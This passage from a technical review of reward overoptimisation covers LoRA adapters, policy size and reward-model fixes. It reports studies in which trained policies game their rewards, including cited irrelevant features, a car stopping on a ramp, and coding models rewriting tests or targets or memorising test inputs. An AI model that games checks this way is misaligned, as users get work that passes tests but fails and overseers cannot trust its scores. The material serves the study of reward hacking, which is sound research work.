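Flow-GRPO was well protected against this failure. The GenEval and text rewards cannot exceed 1, so they have no heavy upper tail. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits the influence of any one image. In a group of 24, an image's advantage stays below 5 however large its reward is. Image quality still collapsed without the KL penalty, because the rule-based rewards did not measure quality.

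## Training a small share of the weights: low-rank adapters

A KL penalty uses extra memory because the developer has to keep a copy of the reference policy loaded throughout training. Sun and colleagues ran PPO without the penalty while training only a small LoRA update, usually called an *adapter*, and the policy did no worse. They suggest that freezing most of the weights already keeps a policy close to its starting point. If so, the many developers who use LoRA to save memory also get some protection against overoptimisation.

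### An experiment with one comparison missing

Sun and colleagues started from AlpacaFarm's instruction-tuned LLaMA 7B and its reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. They added rank-8 adapters to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to the ones before it. They trained only these 16.7 million weights, about 0.2% of the model. This took two GPUs, while AlpacaFarm's full fine-tuning needed eight. They trained each version three times and compared win rates after 100 steps, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

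They also asked the models for biographies of 183 people. An automated tool split each biography into single claims and checked how many were correct.

| Weights trained | KL penalty | Win rate | Correct claims | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | 37.0% | 39.7% | 121 |
| All | yes | 46.7% | 34.5% | 248 |
| LoRA | yes | 47.5% | 39.4% | 171 |
| LoRA | no | 48.2% | 38.4% | 218 |
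| All | no | not run | not run | not run |

The differences in win rate after PPO are small compared with the standard error of a single win rate, about 1.8 percentage points. Using the same instructions for every model removes some of that noise from the comparison, but a gap of 0.8 points is still weak evidence that LoRA is better than full tuning, though it is good evidence that LoRA is not much worse.

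A more serious problem is that the comparison has no run that fine-tunes the whole model without a penalty. Sun and colleagues did not have the hardware for one, and they call this a major caveat. If such a run had also reached about 48%, the penalty would have been unnecessary in a run of this length, whichever weights the team trained. This is quite possible, because Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of nearly all their PPO runs and gold reward still rose a long way before it fell. The full-tuning run with a penalty is not a proper control either, because it comes from a checkpoint that the AlpacaFarm team had released, trained for the equivalent of 40 steps instead of 100. This experiment therefore could not test the hypothesis that LoRA has a regularising effect.

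Other measurements from the same runs count against a strong version of this idea. KL divergence rose steadily in every run. By step 180 it was six times as high without a penalty as with the standard one, so the adapter did not stop the policy from drifting. Win rates were highest at a divergence of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 5 to 12 nats for an answer of 100 tokens, and dropped significantly beyond that. Sun and colleagues recommend early stopping. A penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead gave the highest win rate, 49.8%, so restraining drift was still useful with LoRA.

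The scale of the update mattered more than the penalty. Lowering LoRA's scaling constant α from 64 to 1 reduced the win rate by about six points, although the number of weights in the adapter stayed the same.

Sun and colleagues also propose a warning sign for overoptimisation. In their runs, the proxy reward rose linearly with the square root of the KL divergence per token until that square root reached about 0.4. They went past this point only by deliberately rewarding drift, and the proxy reward then levelled off or fell. But win rates began to drop at 0.12 nats per token (a square root of about 0.35), so the warning would have come slightly late.

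The factual accuracy result is more favourable to LoRA. PPO on all the weights cut the share of correct claims by about five percentage points, while PPO with LoRA cut it by about one. Length explains part of this difference, because the fully tuned model wrote the longest biographies and a longer biography has to include more obscure facts. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because the fully tuned model and the LoRA model without a penalty both made about 13 correct claims per biography, but the fully tuned model made about 24 wrong ones and the LoRA model about 21. The comparison relies on a single fully tuned checkpoint, which another team trained.

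### Whether an exploit fits in a small adapter

An adapter can protect against overoptimisation only if it is too small to learn the exploits. Later work shows that very small adapters can store nearly everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with four versions of them that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. Given the same preceding text, the trained model ranked a different next token first at only 1% to 4% of positions. That token was on average the original model's second-ranked token, and at most of these positions the original model had spread its probability over several tokens. For each of the four versions, the team then trained a rank-32 adapter on the original model to reproduce the trained model's token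 probabilities on 100 problems. With these adapters, which had 0.27% to 0.49% as many weights as the model, the original models matched the trained models' accuracy on two maths benchmarks.

This shows that a small adapter can represent what reinforcement learning taught. Adapters can often also learn it through trial and error, which is harder. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) cites *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) as finding that rank-16 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning when the training settings were well chosen.

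TinyLoRA goes much further. As Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe it, the method first approximates a frozen weight matrix W by its strongest directions, W ≈ UΣVᵀ. It then makes the update

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where the matrices P are random and stay fixed, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trainable. TinyLoRA can reduce a whole policy update to a single trained number. Zhu and colleagues used u = 16 and kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of models trained with rank-64 LoRA.

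In all these cases the reward was for correct answers, so the adapters learned something useful. But many exploits are simple habits, such as writing longer answers or adding a stock phrase, and there is no obvious reason why learning them should take more weights than learning to do better mathematics. The Flow-GRPO image generators lost quality with rank-32 adapters when trained without a penalty.

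Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this in a setting where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. Their policy was Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights. It had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data includes passwords, and the program can work out which of them the decision depends on. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation includes:

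true reward = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One of the flawed rewards checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. An explanation that cites every feature always passes this check.

The team trained a rank-8 adapter with 7.3 million weights, about 0.2% of the model, for 150 steps. Training on the true reward raised the average true reward over two runs from 0.73 to 0.87 on rules the policy had not seen. Training on the flawed reward lowered the true reward to 0.67 in one run and 0.64 in the other. Explanations began citing about eight features when three might have been enough. In one example, five of the eight cited features were irrelevant, so precision was 0.375, recall was 1 and the true reward was 0.55. The flawed reward for that example was 1, the maximum. Explanations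 became slightly shorter during training, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the exploit.

Arunkumar and colleagues then rebuilt the experiment in different software and varied the size of the adapter. The loss in the table is the difference in true reward between training on the true reward and training on the flawed one. The last column gives the same difference for the number of features cited.

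| Policy | Trained weights | Loss of true reward | Extra features cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3 million | 0.084 ± 0.029 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3 million | 0.083 ± 0.028 | 2.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.6 million | 0.017 ± 0.039 | 0.99 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.3 million | 0.071 ± 0.037 | 1.75 |

For Qwen3-4B, training more than five times as many weights made no difference to the loss. For Phi-3.5-mini, the loss was greater with the larger adapter, but the gap is no bigger than its standard error. Both models padded their explanations more with the larger adapter, which is weak evidence that capacity strengthens an exploit. Other factors had bigger effects. The original software gave a loss of 0.218 with an adapter of the same size, for reasons the team could not identify. More supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the loss for Phi-3.5-mini from 0.017 to 0.087 with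 the same small adapter.

These runs show that a rank-8 adapter is large enough for at least one kind of reward hacking. The runs included no comparison with full fine-tuning, and the flawed rewards were hand-built checks, not models of human preference. The exploit was also about as simple as possible. Adapters might still block exploits that require more complicated changes in behaviour, which would fit the suggestion by Rafailov and colleagues that capacity limits make a policy rely on crude features.

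### Rank and training stability

In two other studies from 2026 that varied the rank of the adapter, some models collapsed at high ranks. These collapses are a different failure from overoptimisation, so they are not evidence that small adapters prevent it.

Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B on difficult maths problems at eight ranks, with no KL penalty. Six of them show the pattern:

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
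|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights (millions) | 2.7 | 22 | 87 | 174 | 348 | 696 |
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

The high-rank policies failed to earn the reward, which was mainly for correct answers. This points to unstable training rather than reward hacking, which would have produced a high reward and poor answers.

The number of trained weights can't be the cause by itself, because full fine-tuning trained about 8 billion weights and reached 77.3%. The threshold also moved with the training settings. Rank 64 worked with batches of 64, but its accuracy fell to 8.7% with batches of 128. Kazakov and Javat note that *LoRA Without Regret* reported no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. They attribute the difference to the whole training recipe, including the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates.

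The high-rank adapters left most of their capacity unused. The number of directions each update effectively used, measured by how evenly its size was spread across them, rose only from about 5 at rank 8 to about 18 at rank 256.

*Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) compared ranks 8, 64 and 256 on five models with at most 1.5 billion weights. Each run had 24 hours on one GPU, enough for about 300 updates, and the reward was again mainly for correct maths answers. Higher ranks usually changed the policies more. One sign was a larger fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, entropy fell by 14% at rank 8 and by 93% at rank 256. In DeepScaleR, a model already trained on maths with reinforcement learning, it fell by 7% at rank 8 and by 27% at rank 256.

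The effect of a larger change depended on the model. DeepScaleR improved strongly at rank 256, and its final version solved 40% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 29%. At the same rank, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost much of its accuracy on an easier benchmark, while lower ranks left its accuracy roughly unchanged.

Khan and colleagues conclude that low rank keeps a model close to its starting point, but their runs can't show whether it would do so over longer training. Rank does not limit how far the weights can move, so a low-rank policy that had moved little after 300 updates might have kept moving. If low rank only slows this movement, its effect is much like stopping early, and the developer still has to decide when to stop. Each result also comes from a single run, and every rank used the same learning rate, so a lower rate might have prevented the collapses.

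### A driving planner that changed too many things at once

In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) appear to compare adapter sizes directly. Their planner uses a diffusion model to generate a car's path for the next eight seconds. They adapted it to three areas it had not trained on and measured how far each path strayed sideways from the direction of the starting lane.

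| | Small adapter | Large adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 128 |
| Trained weights | 78,000 | 2.5 million |
| Training goal | copy paths from existing adapters | raise a hand-written reward |
| Training scenes | about 60 from the same region | the 24 test scenes |
| Steps | 300 | 2,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Average sideways distance in the three areas (metres) | 6.1, 4.1, 18.9 | 24.1, 24.3, 24.4 |

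The large adapter strayed furthest in two of the three areas. In the third, the planner without any new adapter strayed further, at 31.9 metres. The large adapter's distances were almost identical in every scene, which suggests that it was converging on much the same path everywhere, as overoptimised image generators converge on one picture.

But the two adapters differ in every row of the table, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The small adapter's figures also depend on the test scenes. On scenes kept out of its training, it strayed by 18.6, 19.3 and 37.8 metres. Li and colleagues blame the training goal, not the capacity. They also say that the large adapter reached the reward's bad optima first, but no run tested this. The closest test is another rank-4 adapter, which trained on the reward for 500 steps and strayed by 6.0, 6.1 and 21.4 metres. It used different scenes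 and a quarter of the steps, so it can't isolate the effect of size either. A proper test would train adapters of several ranks on the same reward and scenes, and compare them at the same level of reward.

The same paper has better evidence that small adapters can do harm. In a separate study of comfort on 500 scenes, the planner without an adapter produced uncomfortable paths, with sharp jerks or swerves, in 0.8% of cases. Small adapters trained on the reward raised this rate to between 80% and 88%. An adapter with the same structure, trained on comparisons between paths plus a term for imitating recorded driving, had a rate of zero. Without the imitation term, training on comparisons produced paths that failed the safety and comfort checks in every scene, with an average planned speed of 167 km/h.

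The researchers switched off one reward-trained adapter in a single layer out of 16, and the share of uncomfortable paths fell from 81.4% to 7.4%, so most of the discomfort came from that layer. This is an extreme case of scaling down a LoRA update after training, and it suggests that the choice of weights to train can matter more than their number.

### What a generalisation bound covers

The mathematical argument that training fewer weights helps a policy generalise is sound, but it concerns the gap between performance on training prompts and on new ones. Overoptimisation creates a different gap, between the learned reward and the true quality of the outputs.

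Suppose a developer trains on m randomly chosen prompts, and a file of C bits is enough to store the finished update. For any one update fixed in advance, the chance that its average reward on the m prompts exceeds its average on all prompts by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²), if rewards lie between 0 and 1. There are at most 2^C different files of C bits, so the chance that this happens for any of them is at most 2^C · e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

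ε = √( (C · log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2m )

A more compressible update therefore has less room to fit the training prompts by luck. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for language models, whose answers are random. With n sampled answers per prompt, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward on new prompts ≥ reward on training prompts − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C · log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)) / 2m )

Their maths dataset had 456,285 prompts, and they sampled 64 answers for each prompt they scored. With δ = 0.05, an update of 5,000 bits would carry a penalty of about 0.07. The rank-1 adapter of Kazakov and Javat has 2.7 million weights. Even at 2.3 bits per weight, its penalty would be about 2.4, which makes the guarantee useless for a reward that cannot exceed 1. Ordinary LoRA is a large update by this standard, and Zhu and colleagues found that it gave no meaningful guarantee for their 4-billion-weight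 model.

They got useful guarantees by compressing in stages. They first trained a rank-64 adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA update to imitate the result, and finally rounded each of the update's numbers to one of five levels. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy.

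The reward in the theorem is the same on both sides of the inequality. A developer who worries about overoptimisation cares about the difference between the training score and true quality, which has two parts:

training score − true quality = (training score − score on new prompts) + (score on new prompts − true quality)

Compression limits how far the proxy reward drops between training and new data, but not how far it exceeds the true reward on new data. In the first flawed-reward run by Arunkumar and colleagues, the policy's explanations had a proxy reward of 1.00 at the end of training and 0.94 on new sets of rules, where their true reward was 0.67. The first gap is 0.06 and the second is 0.27. The policy had learned to cite irrelevant features, and this worked just as well on rules it had never seen, so a tight bound on the first gap would have guaranteed that the exploit kept working.

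The driving planner had a similar problem with new cities. Li and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with about 89,000 weights to imitate recorded driving in three cities, then tested it in Singapore, which was not in the training data. The average sideways distance fell from 8.6 to 5.6 metres. But when the planner controlled a simulated car among traffic that reacted to it, its driving score fell from 0.86 to 0.60.

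The theorem can apply to true quality if the developer uses true scores in it, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the reward in the bound need not be the one used in training. But a developer who can obtain true scores can more easily estimate the policy's quality directly. If people rate one answer to each of 4,096 fresh prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating is at most 0.02 above the policy's true average, with 95% confidence. At the roughly 30 cents per judgement that AlpacaFarm paid, this would cost about $1,200. This method works however many weights the developer trained, provided that the same ratings were not also used to choose the checkpoint.

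## Smaller policies and the exploitation of a wrong reward

A small adapter can learn a reward hack, and the underlying model keeps all its abilities. Training a smaller policy is a stricter limit, because a less capable model may never find the exploit. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide the best-known evidence for this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, where they trained agents of varying capability on deliberately wrong rewards.

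### Nine wrong rewards

The experiments used four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the policy drives some of the cars on a motorway. In the pandemic environment, it tightens or relaxes a city's restrictions, and it receives test results but not the true number of infections. Of the other two policies, one doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes and the other plays the Atari game Riverraid.

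For each environment, the team hand-wrote a true reward and one or more proxies, nine proxies in all. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. Others replaced the goal with something related, such as average speed instead of average commute time. One measured speed only near the point where cars merge.

The team then made the policies more capable in four ways. They increased the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They also trained for longer, let the policy choose its actions more precisely, and reduced the noise in its observations. In the pandemic environment, they reduced the noise by testing more of the population at random.

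With five of the nine proxies, larger policies earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. With four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the policy reached a certain size. Longer training also raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one. More precise actions and better observations lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly unchanged.

The decline was gradual in the insulin environment. The proxy was a medical measure of risk, and the true reward was the patient's expected bill, calculated at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger policies reduced the risk further, but they used so much more insulin that the bill rose. Many patients would choose the larger policy anyway, so this counts as a failure only if one accepts the bill as the true reward.

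In Riverraid, one proxy reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. This mismatch did no such harm, because larger policies steered better, survived longer and collected points along the way, which raised both rewards.

### The car that stopped merging

The clearest sudden change came in a task where a controlled car had to join a motorway from a ramp, with average speed as the proxy for commute time. Smaller policies merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept traffic on the motorway moving. This is much the same exploit as in the traffic simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues.

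Pan and colleagues show the rewards only as curves, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to drive. A car that never arrives counts as taking ten minutes.

| What the controlled car does | Average speed (metres per second) | Average commute (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Merges smoothly | 20 | 50 |
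| Hesitates, then merges | 15 | 67 |
| Stops on the ramp | 23.75 | 68 |

Stopping gives the highest average speed and the longest average commute. Hesitating is worse than merging by both measures, so a policy that merges well can't improve its proxy reward by hesitating slightly more. It has to switch from merging to stopping. This may be why the change was sudden, though the experiment did not test this.

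Such a change makes early stopping less reliable. On the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, true reward changes little near the peak, so stopping slightly late does little harm, but it can do much more when the drop is sudden. A developer can return to a checkpoint from before the drop, but only after measuring true reward often enough to notice it, and good results so far are little evidence that the next checkpoint will be good. Similarly, a reward that worked with one policy may fail with the next larger one.

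Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. For the merging task, they used a set of 23 policies, seven of them problematic, and the trusted policy was a network with only four hidden units. Simple detectors, which measured how far the two policies' action probabilities differed, were unreliable. A difference can also mean that the larger policy drives better.

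### Why policy size mattered less for language models

In the 2022 language-model experiment, by contrast, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policy sizes. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to peak earlier. They suggest that RLHF may work like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. Under a KL penalty, how strongly training favours high-scoring outputs depends on the reward model and the penalty, not on the policy's size. A larger policy would then start from a better prior without optimising the reward model's score more strongly.

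This explanation relies on pretraining. Both language models could already write competent answers before training against the reward model. A traffic policy that starts from random weights has to learn both driving and the exploit from the same reward, so its size affects how well it learns both.

A pretrained policy also has to produce an exploit occasionally before reinforcement learning can make it common. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of policies trained against AI judges, most runs began from policies that supervised training had seeded with the exploits. One unseeded policy produced only five responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800 samples, and no exploit became common.

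The rewards also differed. A hand-written proxy can have one large flaw that affects the whole task, as average speed does, whereas a learned reward model has many smaller errors. Because these errors affect different prompts at different points in training, abrupt changes on single prompts can average out to a smooth curve.

Pan and colleagues compared policies after training, while Gao and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence. Two policies can peak at the same divergence but reach it after different numbers of steps. Finally, a comparison over a fivefold range of sizes could easily miss a threshold that appears over a 100-fold range or more.

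### One reward, several sizes: evidence from 2026

Experiments that train language models of several sizes on the same reward give mixed support for the claim in Wang and colleagues' survey that reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter".

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking in larger models. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model, with 235 billion weights, then judged which outputs were reward hacking and whether each was better or worse than the answer before reinforcement learning.

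| Policy size (billions of weights) | Hacking, structure-only reward | Hacking, reward with answer check | Worse than before, reward with answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

The structure-only reward was unsafe even for the largest model, with 54.9% of its outputs still worse than before training. The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test that gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion weights to 45.5% at 8 billion under the DAPO algorithm, but stayed at 67% to 68% under RLOO.

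In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policy size made little difference to reward hacking. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights learned to answer medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria. All three policies reached similar scores from this weak checker, while a panel of three stronger models gave the larger policies higher scores. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, and that share grew at a comparable rate for every size. The two larger policies trained for fewer steps, so the comparison is not exact.

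*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that bigger policies did more hacking in part of the work. The models had to combine given numbers into a sum that reached a target, inside a small program with its own test file. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test. The true reward is exact because a program can check the arithmetic.

In tests on eight models, training data affected cheating at least as much as model size did. When the models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, one with 3 billion weights and one with 7 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to be cheats, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion weights then cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama3.2-3B and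 Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, but the larger Llama3.1-8B also hardly cheated. Llama3.2-3B reached about 80% when cheats made up at least 5% of a smaller fine-tuning set.

Whether larger policies peak earlier can also depend on the judge. Raychev and colleagues found that they did when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. With a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, the policy with 8 billion weights peaked at step 450, close to the end of the run, and the one with 4 billion peaked at step 420.

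### Capable models that cheat, and weak ones that fail

Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret, because the models differ in much more than size. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave such models coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

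*LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) reports no clear trend. On its quiz, o3 tried to cheat four times, while the less capable o4-mini tried 23 times. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight frontier coding models on 20 tasks and found that more models tended to try cheating on harder tasks. It says the hacking previously reported in Claude models has been resolved in recent versions.

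*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against inferring an effect of model size from such rates. It cites a comparison of two models with the same number of weights, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited a tool-use benchmark 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

A weak model can also satisfy a proxy while doing the real task badly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests that combined them. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Part of that gap must be inability rather than exploitation, though one "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. In either case, the user gets software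 that passes its tests but doesn't work.

### Whether to keep the policy small

Keeping a policy small can be reasonable for a narrow job, such as controlling one machine, if a small network does the job well and the developer has checked its behaviour. Keeping a general-purpose model small greatly lowers the quality it can reach. With the verdict-only judge of 4 billion weights, Raychev and colleagues measured a best rating of 1,013 for the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion weights, and 1,736 for the one with 8 billion. On the usual chess scale, that gap means the gold judge would choose the larger policy's story about 98% of the time.

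Small policies may be more useful for forecasting. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset, and onset varied even between repeated runs of the same recipe.

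Their simulator gives each training prompt a probability of producing a correct answer, a hack or something else. At every simulated step, it samples some outcomes and updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real runs, which include how one prompt's outcomes affect other prompts. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the larger one. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe.

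Sudden changes can therefore sometimes be predicted. But the simulator only works if a detector already recognises the loophole and the loophole appears in the small runs. The behaviour of the larger traffic policies did not appear in the smaller ones. Waiting until half of all answers exploit the loophole also means stopping very late.

In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, improving the reward did more than changing the policy's size. On a ten-point scale, the 2-billion-weight model improved by 0.21 points on average with the answer-checking reward, while the 32-billion-weight model got 0.64 points worse with the structure-only reward.

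## Repairing the reward model instead of stopping sooner

Early stopping leaves the reward model's errors in place. It keeps the quality gained before those errors began to reduce it, but the same errors will affect the next policy trained against that reward model. Under the 2022 scaling law, with the invented coefficients used earlier (a = 1 and b = 0.4), stopping exactly at the peak of 20 nats gives a gold reward of 1.8. If a better reward model lowered b to 0.32, stopping at 20 nats would give 2.3, and the new peak would be 2.7.

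Larger reward models and more comparisons lower b, but they are expensive. Researchers have also tried making better use of existing comparisons, combining several reward models, and retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

### Why one pass through the comparisons is often enough

Developers often train a reward model on each comparison only once. The loss of InstructGPT's reward model on held-out comparisons could rise after a single pass. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) attributes this overfitting to options that appear in very few comparisons.

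Their simplest example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 has a 73% chance of winning any of these comparisons. A thousand results are enough to estimate the gap between options 1 and 2 closely. But there is a 27% chance that option 3 wins its only comparison, and the loss for that comparison is then

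−log σ(r₃ − r₁)

This loss is 0.31 when option 3 scores 1 point higher, 0.05 at 3 points and 0.00005 at 10 points. It never reaches a minimum, so full training pushes the estimated reward of option 3 towards infinity. A policy optimised against this reward model will always choose option 3, which is worth nothing. A KL penalty of fixed strength can't prevent this, because a large enough reward outweighs it.

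The danger grows with the number of rarely compared options. If 20 inferior options were each compared with option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them would win is 99.8%. Comparisons of language-model answers are similar, since most answers appear only once. The example exaggerates the problem, because it treats every option separately. A neural network scores answers by features they share, so evidence about one answer also affects the scores of others.

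Zhu and colleagues also show why stopping the reward model's training early helps. If all rewards start out equal, a single gradient step on the whole dataset gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, option 1 has about 731 wins and 270 losses, so its balance of 461 keeps it far ahead of option 3, which has a balance of 1. Option 2 is exactly as good as option 3 but has a balance of −462, so the scores are still poor estimates.

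### Softening the labels

Iterative data smoothing trains for more passes but changes the labels after each one. The label y of a comparison starts at 1, meaning that the recorded winner is certainly better. After each pass, the method mixes in the reward model's own prediction:

new y = (1 − w) · old y + w · σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The language-model experiments used a w of 0.7. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a 55% chance after the first pass, the label drops from 1 to 0.69. If that chance is 57% after the second pass, the label then drops to 0.60.

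When two options are compared often, the reward model learns the gap between them before their labels have changed much. If they are compared only once, the label falls towards one half before the scores have moved far, so a single lucky win has little effect.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with a gold model of 6 billion weights and reward models of 125 million to 3 billion weights, which they trained on conversations. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while the loss with smoothed labels kept falling. For each method, they chose the reward model with the lowest validation loss and optimised a policy against it with PPO, so the ordinary reward model already had the benefit of early stopping. Gold reward still began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the one trained on smoothed labels.

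The advantage may depend on noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so the labels sometimes favoured the worse answer. In the 2022 experiment the labels always favoured the better answer, and Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model for four passes instead of one made no difference to gold reward.

Smoothing needs no new human labels, but it requires extra passes through the comparisons and a new set of predictions after each. It also needs its own stopping point, because if training continued indefinitely, every label would settle at one half and every answer would get the same reward. The researchers therefore went back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after each pass. They also devised a version without this flaw, but it performed worse and overfitted. The policy's gold reward had not fallen by the end of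 their runs, though it might have fallen in longer ones.

Validation results are only a rough guide to which reward model to use. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each as the gold model with the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they measured how much gold reward a policy gained from training on the proxy, as a fraction of what it gained from training on the gold model. The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this fraction under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. For PPO, accuracy was a better predictor when the test pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, presumably because an optimised policy produces mostly high-scoring answers.

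### Several reward models instead of one

An exploit often depends on a quirk of one particular network. Coste and colleagues therefore trained an *ensemble* of five reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same pretrained model. The five differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layers and in the order of the training data. The researchers tried three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r₅ of an answer:

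- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five scores.
- **Variance-penalised:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

An invented example with λ = 0.5 shows how these differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Exploit of one model | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
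| Exploit of all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks both exploits above the good answer. The other two rules reject the exploit that one model overrates, but no rule rejects the exploit that all five overrate.

The main experiments used reward models with 44 million weights and best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, the ensembles raised final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gold reward did not fall when the ensemble's scores were combined using the worst-case or variance-penalised rule. With noisy labels, it did fall when the scores were averaged, as one would expect if individual models were making large errors.

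Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model had needed a coefficient of 0.2.

An ensemble of this kind needs no extra labels, but the developer has to fine-tune several copies of the reward model and run all of them on every answer. Four or five members were enough in these experiments. Five models of 44 million weights are together less than a sixth the size of the 1.4-billion-weight policy, so the extra computation was modest. Reward models as big as the policy would need much more, although the cautious rules still improved results with reward models of 1.3 billion weights.

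### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached less hopeful conclusions using real human preferences. They suspected that ensemble members with the same pretraining would share errors. To test this, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

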